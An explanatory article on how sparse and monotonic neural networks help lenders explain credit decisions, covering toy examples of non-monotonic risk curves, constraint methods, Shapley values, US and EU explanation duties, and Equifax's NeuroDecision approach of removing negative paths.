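# Sparse and Monotonic Neural Networks as a Way to Explain Model Decisions to Regulators

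## What sparsity and monotonicity mean in a neural network

Sparsity and monotonicity are two restrictions that developers place on neural networks to make their decisions easier to explain. A sparse network has few inputs, few internal connections or few units active at one time. In a monotonic network, raising a given input can move the output in only one direction, so one more missed payment never improves a credit score, for example. Regulators are interested in both because banks and insurers use machine learning for decisions about individual people, and a lender that turns someone down often has a legal duty to give reasons.

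### What the network computes

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable constants. Its inputs are numbers that describe a case, such as an applicant's income, debts and missed payments. At least one layer of hidden units lies between the inputs and the output. Each unit in the first layer has its own constant, called a weight, for every input. It multiplies each input by its weight, sums the products, adds a further constant and applies a simple non-linear function to the total. ReLU, a common choice, turns a negative total into zero and leaves a positive total unchanged. Any later layers do the same to the results of the layer before, and the last one produces the output, perhaps an estimated risk of default. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the known outcomes in past data.

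A toy case shows what can go wrong. Suppose that the only input is the number of missed payments, m, and that training has produced a network with two hidden units:

risk = ReLU(m) − 1.5 × ReLU(m − 2)

The computed risk is 0, 1 and 2 for zero, one and two missed payments, then falls to 1.5 for three and 1 for four. This unintended fall could come from a few past borrowers who missed many payments and still repaid, or from chance if the data contained nobody with more than two missed payments.

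Anyone can find that fault by hand, but real networks are harder to check. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, attributes the difficulty to the number of parameters, which can exceed the number of data points, and to the many non-linear steps between input and output. Linear regression is easier to interpret. If the coefficient for age is 2, each extra year adds two points to the score, all else equal (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, *Explaining Explainability*, 2025). A weight deep inside a network has no comparable interpretation. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2020) describes such parameters as abstract and disconnected from the real world.

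Looking at the hidden units instead of the weights doesn't help much, because a unit often responds to several unrelated things. One hypothesis, superposition, is that an ordinary network approximates a much larger and more orderly one by representing more concepts than it has units. Fan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, also count commercial motives among the obstacles to interpretability, since an opaque model is harder for a competitor to copy.

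### Few inputs, few connections, few active units

One response is to restrict the model before or during training so that there is less to explain. Du, Liu and Hu's 2018 survey, *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, briefly describes two such restrictions for classifiers in general: "enforcing sparsity terms or imposing semantic monotonicity constraints in classification models." It cites a 2014 position paper by Freitas on whether people can comprehend classification models. Du and colleagues used "sparsity" to mean that a model should use relatively few features, or inputs. Later researchers have also removed some of the connections inside the network, which is a different kind of sparsity and helps different people.

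A network with 20 inputs and 50 hidden units has 1,000 weights in its first layer. Cutting the inputs to five leaves 250 weights. The network's internal calculations may be as tangled as before, but a refusal now has only five possible reasons, because the model cannot base a decision on a factor it never receives. Short lists are also easier for people to understand. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an estimate that people can follow only about seven rules or nodes.

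In a network with weight sparsity, most of the weights are exactly zero. If the example network keeps all 20 inputs but nine in ten of its weights are set to zero, a hundred connections remain, two per hidden unit on average. All 20 inputs may still affect the decision, so this does little for a rejected applicant, but an engineer can follow a path from input to output. Developers can remove weights from a trained network, which is called pruning, or hold most weights at zero during training. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) used the second method on small language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Their sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. They then searched for circuits, which are small sets of a network's parts that are enough to reproduce one of its behaviours. On simple tasks the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than in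 ordinary models of comparable quality, though for a model of a given size more zeros meant less capability. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the remaining weights individually.

A network can also keep all 1,000 weights and have few active units. For any one applicant, perhaps five of the 50 hidden units have nonzero outputs, and only those five are needed to explain the score. The next applicant may activate a different five, so this makes single decisions easier to explain, but not the model as a whole. Gao and colleagues imposed a mild version of this too, with about one activation in four nonzero. They also warn that the term "sparse" can be confusing. Engineers call "mixture-of-experts" models sparse because only some blocks of the network run on each input, but nearly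 all the weights in such a model are nonzero.

Developers can also restrict which inputs may combine. In an additive model, the output is a sum of separate functions, each of one input or a few, so a person can plot every function. The functions can be as curved as needed to fit the data, but one input can change another's effect only if both are in the same function.

### Monotonicity and the choice of direction

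Sparsity would not have fixed the toy network, which has only one input and two hidden units but still counts a fourth missed payment in the borrower's favor. Monotonicity addresses that fault directly. Let x stand for the constrained inputs and z for the rest. The function f is monotonic in x if f(x, z) ≤ f(x′, z) whenever x ≤ x′ and z stays the same. With several constrained inputs, x ≤ x′ means that none of them is larger in x than in x′. For an input that should lower the output, the developer reverses its sign and applies the same rule.

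The definition allows the output to stay flat over some range, and it allows a missed payment to have a large effect for one applicant and a tiny effect for another. It also does not determine the result when two changes have opposite effects, so someone who misses a payment and doubles their income may properly end up with a better score. Nor does it determine which of two inputs should matter more. For that, developers use pairwise monotonicity, a rule that one input must affect the output at least as strongly as another. For example, a payment 90 days late should count against the borrower at least as much as one 30 days late.

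A monotonicity constraint is "semantic" when a person sets its direction from what the input means, even if the data show the opposite trend. *Using an Ant Colony Optimization Algorithm for Monotonic Regression Rule Discovery* (Brookhouse and Otero, 2016) describes semantic constraints as existing knowledge of a field that developers build into a model. Its example is that people expect a larger home to cost more.

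Data sometimes contradict the expected direction. Du and colleagues describe a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and contained a rule that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern was real, because patients with asthma received more aggressive treatment and did better. But a hospital that used the rule to decide who needed urgent care would withhold the treatment that had lowered these patients' risk. A semantic constraint would have kept the rule out, but it would also have kept anyone from noticing the pattern, which Du and colleagues present as a small discovery. Choosing a direction is therefore a judgement that carries risks either way, and some inputs, such as age, may have no defensible direction. A developer who imposes these constraints has to write down an expected direction for each constrained input, and an outsider can read and dispute that list without understanding the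 network.

### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint holds for every possible input. The simplest way to impose one, described in Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto's *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025), is to forbid negative weights and use only activation functions that never decrease. Raising an input then either raises each hidden unit or leaves it unchanged, and the same holds for every later layer up to the output. The −1.5 in the toy network would not be allowed. These restrictions also limit the functions a network can represent. With ReLU units and no negative weights, it can produce only convex curves, so each further missed payment must add at least as much risk as the one before. A lender may well believe that the first missed payment adds the most risk, and designers have had to find ways around the restriction.

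A soft constraint leaves the architecture unchanged and adds a penalty to training. *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) proposes such a penalty for use with any deep network. In outline, the training algorithm checks the slope of the output at each example in the data and adds a penalty wherever the slope has the wrong sign. It checks the slope only at those examples, so if no borrower in the training data had missed more than two payments, the toy network would incur no penalty and the fall at three would remain. Sartor and colleagues point out more generally that such penalties do not guarantee monotonicity and generalize poorly to cases unlike the training data.

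Brookhouse and Otero argue for soft constraints because a rigid rule can reject a good model over a small violation, and noisy data may call for a more lenient rule. *A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a compromise in which developers train with a penalty until no violation remains in the training data, then run a separate algorithm that tries to prove monotonicity over the whole range of inputs. Such proofs can require a lot of computation, and Sartor and colleagues say some of the older methods may require too much to be practical.

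A lender can truthfully tell a regulator that a missed payment never helps an applicant if the network has a hard monotonicity constraint or a completed proof shows that it is monotonic. If the network was trained with a penalty alone, the lender can say only that it found no exception among the cases it checked.

### Explaining the model afterwards

The alternative is to train whatever network predicts best and explain it later. Du and colleagues call a model intrinsically interpretable if its own structure supplies the explanation, and call an explanation post-hoc if a second method produces it for an existing model. The post-hoc route doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, but it does reduce faithfulness, the degree to which the explanation describes what the model computes. Fan and colleagues argue that some loss of faithfulness is unavoidable, because an explanation that matched the model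 in every respect would be the model. Researchers and standards bodies don't use the terms consistently. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reserve "interpretability" for an understanding of the inner workings and "explainability" for reasons given for an output, and they note that the US standards body NIST uses the words more or less the other way round.

The post-hoc method that matters most in lending is Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide the gap between a prediction and a reference value among the inputs. The simplest way to compute them starts with a reference applicant and replaces the reference values with the real applicant's values one at a time, recording how much each replacement changes the output. This is repeated for every possible order of replacement, and the changes are averaged for each input. The averages always add up to the whole gap, a property that *Explaining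 Risks* (2025), a paper on financial models, lists among the axioms that define the method. Bauer and colleagues give an example with SHAP, a widely used version in which the reference is the average prediction. The average credit score is 650 and Alice's is 720. High income adds 30 points, the absence of late payments 25, low debt relative to income 20 and a long credit history 10, while a new account subtracts 10 and heavy use of existing credit subtracts 5, for a total of 70.

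Bauer and colleagues caution against reading such a list as advice, because a positive value does not mean that more of the input would raise the score. In the toy network, an applicant with three missed payments has a risk of 1.5. If the reference applicant has none, missed payments get a Shapley value of +1.5, even though a fourth would lower the risk. If the reference applicant has two, the value is −0.5, and the same missed payments appear to count in the applicant's favour. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that data in tables, the usual kind in lending, rarely offer a neutral reference point. In a monotonic network, if the reference is a single applicant with fewer missed payments, every replacement raises the risk or leaves it unchanged, so the Shapley value cannot be negative, though its size still depends on the reference.

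A built-in constraint may reduce accuracy, and the effect has to be measured case by case. Du and colleagues expect a trade-off. Bauer and colleagues add that a simple model can perform better than a complex one on new data when the process behind the data is itself simple, though they doubt that credit markets are like that. The usual measure of a credit model's accuracy is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen one who repaid. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Lenders often quote the Gini instead, which is twice the AUC minus one, so an AUC of 0.80 is a Gini of 0.60. The choice of test data matters as much as the measure. Borrowers set aside at random from the training period experienced the same economic conditions as the borrowers used for training, so an out-of-time sample, drawn from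 a later period, is a stricter test.

### Who needs the explanation

How much sparsity and monotonicity help depends on who needs the explanation. ACPR (2020), the French supervisor of banks and insurers, distinguishes between explanations for customers, for staff who make decisions, and for people who validate and monitor a model. For credit decisions, the most important audiences are the person affected, the firm's own validators and the supervisor.

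A rejected applicant wants to know why the answer was no, whether the decision rests on a mistake, and what would change it. In the United States, the lender replies with an adverse action notice, which may use reason codes, short standard statements of the factors that lowered a score. Du and colleagues think that listing every input's contribution overwhelms lay readers, and suggest giving something like the top two reasons. A model with few inputs, each with a known direction of effect, suits this purpose well.

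Validators work for the firm but independently of the people who built the model. They judge whether the design is sound, so they need to know how the model behaves across all applicants, including kinds the firm has not yet seen. A hard constraint lets them skip one class of tests. They are also the people most likely to use a circuit diagram, though perhaps no one will.

Finally, the supervisor wants to know whether the firm understands and controls its model, and whether patterns across many decisions suggest unlawful discrimination. Bauer and colleagues stress that one applicant's Shapley values are poor evidence of such patterns, because the contribution of an input such as gender can differ from person to person. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect the supervisor's answer to be "yes, to a certain extent", with the threshold depending on how the model is used and what the assessor requires.

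## What lenders must explain in the United States and the European Union

In both the United States and the European Union, a lender that turns down an applicant must explain the decision, but the requirements differ. American law requires the lender to name the main factors that counted against the applicant. European law also lets the applicant ask how an automated system used their data. Bank supervisors set out most of their expectations in guidance, which has less force than a statute, a regulation or a court ruling. Lenders also follow their own customs, which outsiders can easily mistake for law.

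### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids US lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex, religion and age. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes. A lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A notice of refusal must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the lender may not say merely that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score, so it cannot just report its network's score and the cutoff.

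The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, explains what counts as a reason. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant would not see what it has to do with repaying a loan (the commentary's example is "age of automobile"). There is no fixed number of reasons, though the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help. A lender whose network has 600 inputs therefore sends about as long a list as one whose network has six, but has to identify the principal reasons among many more factors.

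The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A notice can therefore be accurate even if the model is not monotonic. With the toy network of the previous section, the lender could accurately give "missed payments" as the reason for refusing someone with three of them, although a fourth would have lowered that person's risk score. The applicant would learn that missed payments hurt them, but not whether another would raise or lower the score.

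The wording of a lender's stated reason can imply whether a factor was too high or too low. Regulation B's sample forms include a checklist of common reasons. Some are neutral, such as length of residence, but others, such as insufficient income for the amount requested, imply a direction. If a network lowered an applicant's score because their income was unusually high, a lender that ticked the insufficient-income box would be giving a false reason. Under the CFPB's instructions, the lender must add any missing factor to the form, or tick "other" and explain. In a separate circular on AI and complex credit models, the CFPB warned lenders against relying on the checklist when its reasons do not accurately describe the decision.

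#### Choosing the principal reasons

The commentary accepts various methods for choosing the reasons and describes two. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average. In the first, the average comes from applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. In the second, it comes from all applicants. Here is an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 200:

| Factor | Rejected applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
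|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 70 | 80 | 100 |
| Existing debt | 40 | 60 | 65 |
| Length of residence | 70 | 60 | 75 |
| Total | 180 | 200 | 240 |

The first method gives existing debt as the main reason (20 points short), followed by payment history (10 short), and does not list length of residence as a reason. The second method ranks payment history first (30 short), debt second (25 short) and residence third (5 short). Both answers comply. The explanation depends on the comparison group, just as a Shapley value depends on the reference applicant. On an additive scorecard like this one, the gaps in the second method are the Shapley values measured against the average of all applicants.

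Both methods assume that each factor has its own points, which is true of an additive model but not of an ordinary network, where factors act jointly. The commentary also accepts any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of these two, but it does not explain how a lender could show this for a model that has no points to compare. An additive structure removes this difficulty, but monotonicity alone does not, because it does not determine how to divide a joint effect between two factors.

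A notice can be defective even if it explains the network correctly, because the network may be only one part of the decision. If the network passes an applicant and a loan officer then refuses them, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the network looked at the same factors. If a fixed rule refuses everyone with a past bankruptcy, the lender must give the bankruptcy as the reason. If a borderline case goes from the network to an officer, who refuses it, the reasons must come from both.

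### Key factors behind a credit score

A second US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), applies when a lender relies on information from a credit bureau. If the lender used a credit score in the decision, its notice must include the score, the range of possible scores, the date and source of the score, and up to four key factors that lowered it. The notice can include a fifth factor if the number of recent inquiries into the person's credit file is among the key factors. The Federal Reserve Board (2011) set out these requirements when it implemented an amendment in the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law passed after the 2008 crisis.

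The FCRA defines key factors as the elements that lowered a particular person's score, listed in order of the size of their effect. A credit bureau must therefore rank these elements for each person, and monotonicity does not provide that ranking. The statute does not specify how to derive ranked reason codes from a network.

The two laws overlap, but neither replaces the other. Under the commentary to Regulation B, a lender does not meet the ECOA's requirement to give reasons for its lending decision by listing the key factors behind a credit score or by stating that it obtained a credit report. If the lender refused credit because the report showed overdue debts, it must state that reason in the notice.

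A short list of inputs explains less when one of them is a score bought from a credit bureau. The score condenses many facts about the applicant's history, so a lender whose network has only five inputs can explain its own model completely and still depend on the bureau to explain the score.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB said that lenders had to give specific reasons for refusing credit even if their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. The agency withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, in a batch of 67 guidance documents.

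The duty still applies because it never depended on the circular. Regulation B requires specific and accurate reasons, and neither the rule nor its commentary has an exception for complicated models. The withdrawal removed the agency's plain statement that the rule covers algorithms, and some lenders may take that as a sign that the agency will be slower to enforce the rule. But a lender that used an inscrutable network and guessed at the reasons would still be breaking the rule.

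In April 2026 the agency amended Regulation B, with effect from 21 July. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, criticizes the amendment but lists the rules on refusal notices among the parts that the agency did not change. The relevant change concerns discrimination. Regulation B had long recognized an "effects test", under which a neutral lending criterion could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. The lender could defend the criterion by showing that it served a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less unequal way.

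The amended rule states that the ECOA does not provide for this test. A claim under Regulation B must now show intentional discrimination, which includes deliberately using a neutral criterion as a stand-in for a protected characteristic. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* points out that the Fair Housing Act and state lending laws may still impose liability for effects alone, so mortgage lenders in particular have reason to keep testing for them. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organization, has asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the rule. If it wins, lenders will again have to be ready to justify unequal effects under Regulation B.

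A model with few inputs makes that justification easier to prepare, because the lender has fewer criteria to defend and fewer alternatives to try. But neither sparsity nor monotonicity makes the model's effects on different groups more equal. A model can raise an applicant's score for every increase in income and still reject one group far more often than another.

### What US bank supervisors expect

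Supervisors look at the model more than at the individual refusal. For 15 years their main text in the United States was SR 11-7, guidance on managing the risk that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because of a faulty or misused model. On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced it with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve Board published as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the same guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026), its Bulletin 2026-13.

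SR 26-2 mentions interpretability only once, in the passage on "conceptual soundness", the part of validation in which reviewers assess a model's design, assumptions and data. It says that evaluating the underlying theory may be important for some models, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. Interpretability is one option among several. The guidance does not define it, set a minimum for it or favor built-in explanations over post-hoc ones, and it does not mention monotonicity or sparsity.

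Sparsity and monotonicity could still be useful to a bank that follows the guidance. Validators are supposed to document and assess the main modelling choices and "qualitative judgments", which would include a list of required directions. The guidance also recommends comparing predictions with real outcomes, especially where a design relies heavily on expert judgment. If a bank forces its network to treat every additional loan application as a sign of risk, and later data show that people with many applications repay unusually well, this comparison should expose the mistake. The guidance counts both complexity and the number of critical assumptions as sources of risk, so a monotonicity constraint can reduce the risk from complexity while adding to the risk from assumptions.

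Models bought from vendors are harder to validate because the vendor may keep the code, data or method secret. The bank should still understand the model's design and monitor its results. A vendor could disclose the model's inputs and the direction in which each is guaranteed to move the output, without revealing the weights. The bank's validators would then have at least some specific claims to test.

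The guidance sets no enforceable standards and states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Under a footnote, supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, though it may also matter to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models.

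The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing. It covers other AI, such as a network that scores loan applications, but not a language model that reads bank statements and writes a recommendation. Banks are to work out suitable controls for the excluded systems from their general risk management. US bank supervisors have therefore not yet set specific expectations for the kind of model that Gao and colleagues study in their work on sparse language models. The OCC says in a bulletin that the regulators plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI. The same bulletin rescinded the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

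### How European courts read the right to an explanation

In the European Union, explanation rights come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, decisions authorized by law, and decisions made with the person's explicit consent. All three require safeguards, which under the contract and consent exceptions must include at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

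#### Who has to explain

Credit decisions often involve two firms, and each could say the other is responsible. An example is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a Court of Justice of the European Union case usually called the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

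The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the bureau would have no duty to explain, and the lender would have the duty but generally not the information. A bureau that builds a scoring network therefore cannot leave the explanation to the banks that buy its scores, at least where those scores play a determining role.

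#### What the explanation has to contain

In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract at €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the assessment.

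A court in Vienna appointed an expert to say what information CK should receive. This included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor and the exact intervals within which different data get the same value. She was also to receive a list of scores from the six months before and after her own so that she could check this information.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, and the complexity of the calculations does not excuse the company from meeting it. The explanation must let CK understand which of her data the system used. The Court's non-binding press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025),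 adds "and how they have been used". On this point, European law requires more than Regulation B, which allows a lender to name a factor without explaining it further.

The judges also suggested that the Vienna court could find an explanation sufficient if it told CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. They did not make this a general requirement, but monotonicity is more useful here than anywhere else in these texts.

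The toy network shows why, since its computed risk is 0, 1, 2, 1.5 and 1 for zero to four missed payments. If the lender accepts a risk of 1 or less, it accepts people with zero, one or four missed payments and rejects those with two or three. To explain the decision accurately to someone with three, the lender would have to say that it would have accepted them with at most one missed payment or at least four. In a monotonic network, each constrained input has at most one threshold when the other inputs stay fixed, so the lender can say "with one missed payment or fewer, we would have accepted you" and know that it would not also have accepted some higher number.

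Having few inputs helps too. With 20 inputs, there are 20 ways to choose a single input to change and 190 ways to choose a pair. With five inputs, there are five ways to choose one and ten ways to choose a pair.

Weight sparsity does little to help the applicant here, but an expert advising a data protection authority might well find a network with few connections easier to examine. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law may not give trade secrets priority in every case, as an Austrian provision had done. The ruling does not oblige companies to build sparse networks.

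Article 5 of the GDPR also directly favours using few inputs, because it requires personal data to be relevant and "limited to what is necessary" for their purpose. A lender that feeds hundreds of facts about a person into a network should be able to say why it needs them. The rule concerns only the input data, so a lender could comply while using a densely connected network with five inputs.

### Newer European rules

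The new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) has applied since 20 November 2026. Article 18 covers creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing of personal data, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on such processing. The consumer can ask for human intervention, including a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment and of the logic and risks of the automated processing. They can also state their view and request a review. A bank that uses automated processing but has staff decide every application may therefore fall outside Article 22 and still owe an explanation under the directive. The directive also forbids lenders to use data from social networks in these assessments, so a neural network used for them cannot take such data as input.

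The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the firm using it to interpret and properly use its output. The provider must also supply instructions that describe the system's capabilities and limits. A bank that builds its own scoring network, rather than buying one, would have to meet these requirements itself. Article 86 gives the person affected by a decision a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in it and of the decision's main elements, to the extent that other EU law does not already provide this right.

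No lender has to meet Article 13 yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amendment delaying them came into force on 27 July. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems in areas such as access to essential services, which includes credit scoring. Some other high-risk systems have until August 2028, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year of full effect. Lawyers could argue about whether the delay covers Article 86, which is in a later chapter of the Act. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so it is hard to see how it could work before the high-risk rules apply.

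The European Banking Authority, which coordinates bank supervision across the EU, issued guidelines on loan origination in 2020. It asks banks that use automated models for credit decisions to understand the models' assumptions and limits and to be able to trace and audit them. It also advises banks to consider developing an interpretable model if they will need explanations when using it. This is the closest any of these texts comes to recommending built-in interpretability, but it is supervisory guidance, which is less binding than the GDPR, and it leaves the choice to the bank. A sparse or monotonic network would be a reasonable way to follow the advice, as would an ordinary linear scorecard.

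### Does any rule require monotonicity?

None of the laws, rulings or guidance described above requires that a risk score not fall when a risk factor rises. Some technical papers nevertheless treat this property, called monotonicity, as a legal requirement. For example, *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) states that monotonicity constraints "are imposed by regulation in credit scoring", but it cites no rule for this.

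Regulation B slightly suggests that models need not be monotonic. A lender must disclose a factor even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant, and it need not say in which direction the factor worked. These provisions would make little sense if every factor had to have an obvious direction. The European rulings require an intelligible account of what the system did, which a lender could give for a non-monotonic model, though it would be awkward.

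One American provision resembles a constraint on direction. Regulation B allows a statistically sound scoring system to use age, but the system may not treat applicants aged 62 or over less favourably than the younger age group it favours most. If people between 45 and 54 get 30 points for their age, the most of any younger group, a 70-year-old must get at least 30. This rule orders age groups but does not require monotonicity, because the points can rise and fall in any pattern below the age of 62. A developer who wants to use age in a network would need to guarantee this ordering, and it may be easiest to leave age out.

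German law permits scoring only if the data are demonstrably relevant to the prediction under a scientifically recognized statistical method. The German court in the SCHUFA case had serious doubts that this provision is compatible with EU law. Even if it is, a relevant input need not affect risk in only one direction. An input could be highly predictive even if risk rises and then falls as its value increases.

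Supervisors do not ask for monotonicity, but their questions can lead a bank to adopt it. If a fourth missed payment improves a score, a validator will want a reason and is unlikely to accept that the network simply learned the pattern. The bank may then constrain the model so that additional missed payments cannot improve the score, or it may keep the pattern if it finds a good explanation. SR 26-2 allows both.

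Using monotonic constraints is a custom among lenders, and it has sensible motives. Lenders like to write "too many missed payments" instead of "missed payments", and that wording has to be true of the model. A monotonic constraint makes it much easier to justify using the same few phrases for millions of applicants. The credit bureau Equifax designed a monotonic scoring network partly with reason codes in mind. A lender that adopts the practice for these reasons is going beyond what the rules demand, and it should not tell a supervisor or a customer that the law required it.

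Checking whether an arbitrary trained ReLU network is monotonic is co-NP-complete, as earlier work established and Wurm also shows, so no known method can settle every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the network. If a regulator made monotonicity compulsory, lenders would have a strong incentive to use networks that are monotonic by construction, because they could prove compliance from the design.

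### The duties side by side

| Duty and its force | Who receives the explanation | What it must contain | Do sparsity or monotonicity help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B, refusal notice (US law) | The applicant | The specific principal reasons, accurately described; not how or why they counted | Few inputs: yes, fewer candidate reasons. Monotonicity: mainly if the wording implies a direction |
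| FCRA, score disclosure (US law) | The applicant, if the lender used a credit score | The score, its range, date and source, and up to four key factors, or five if inquiries are one of them | Few inputs: yes. Monotonicity: helps with the direction of a factor, not with the ranking |
| SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13 (US guidance, not enforceable) | The bank's validators and, indirectly, its supervisor | Evidence that the design is sound and the results hold up; interpretability measures are optional | Both can serve as evidence. Weight sparsity may help a technical reviewer |
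| GDPR Articles 15 and 22 (EU law) | The person who asks about an automated decision | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data; possibly what change would have altered the result | Few inputs: yes. Monotonicity: yes, at most one threshold per constrained input |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 (EU law, since 20 November 2026) | The consumer, on request | A clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing | Much as under the GDPR |
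| European Banking Authority loan guidelines (EU guidance) | The bank's management and its supervisor | The model's assumptions and limits, and a record that others can audit | Both are ways to build an interpretable model, which banks should consider |
| AI Act, Article 13 (EU law, from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring) | The lender that uses the system | Instructions and enough transparency to interpret the output | Both give the provider simple facts to state. Neither is compulsory |
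| AI Act, Article 86 (EU law; depends on the high-risk rules) | The person affected, on request | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements | Few inputs: yes. Monotonicity: somewhat. Neither explains the role of human staff |

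## Equifax's monotonic credit-scoring network

Equifax, one of the three large US credit bureaus, sells a neural network for credit scoring that it constrains to be monotonic in every input. The company calls the method NeuroDecision Technology and designed it so that the same network can compute a score and supply the reason codes for it. White, Boardman and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating statistical rigor and domain expertise with Responsible AI*, date the first patent filing to March 2015 and the first products to 2018. The patents describe the method in enough detail to follow step by step. The evidence on how well it works comes from Equifax, which ran all the tests described below, including one that the Spanish central bank supervised.

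When Equifax launched NeuroDecision, it advertised the product as the first "regulatory-compliant" machine learning system for credit scoring and said that regulators had reviewed it, according to BIIA's *This innovative technology paves the road for neural network modeling*. Their review does not imply that they approved it, and *Predictive Models with Explanatory Concepts*, by Equifax researchers Turner and McBurnett (2019), quotes the Federal Reserve's statement that Regulation B "neither requires nor endorses any particular method of credit analysis".

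### Why removing negative paths works

A path is a route from one input to the output that passes through one unit in each hidden layer. A network with 56 inputs and two hidden layers of ten and five units has 56 × 10 × 5 = 2,800 paths. The sign of a path is the sign of the product of its weights. For example, a path with weights of 0.5, −2 and −1 is positive because their product is +1. NeuroDecision allows no negative paths once developers have reversed the sign of any input that should lower the output.

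To see why the rule is enough, suppose that one input rises slightly. Along each path, the network multiplies the change by every weight and by the slope of the activation function at every hidden unit. The output changes by the sum of these effects:

slope of the output = sum over all paths of (product of the weights) × (product of the activation slopes)

Activation functions that never decrease have no negative slopes. If no path is negative either, every term in the sum is zero or more for any applicant's data, so the output cannot fall as the input rises. Equifax's patents use S-shaped activation functions, such as the logistic function, but the same argument works for ReLU, whose slope is either zero or one.

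Here is an invented network that computes risk from u, the share of a credit card limit that the borrower is using:

risk = 2u − 3 × max(0, u − 0.5)

The network has one path with a product of 2 and another with a product of −3. The second path has an effect only when u, the share of the credit limit used, is above 0.5. The risk is 1.0 for someone who uses half their limit but only 0.6 for someone who uses 90% of it. Without the negative path, the risk at 90% would be 1.8. In practice, training would also adjust the remaining weights to fit the data.

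The rule is sufficient for monotonicity but not necessary. If the 3 in the formula were a 1, the risk would rise with a slope of 2 up to half the limit and a slope of 1 after that. It would never fall, but the network would still have a negative path, so the rule would forbid it. The rule would not forbid the function itself, because another network computes the same risk without a negative path:

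risk = u + 0.5 − max(0, 0.5 − u)

Its second path has two negative weights, one on u and one on the hidden unit, which cancel out.

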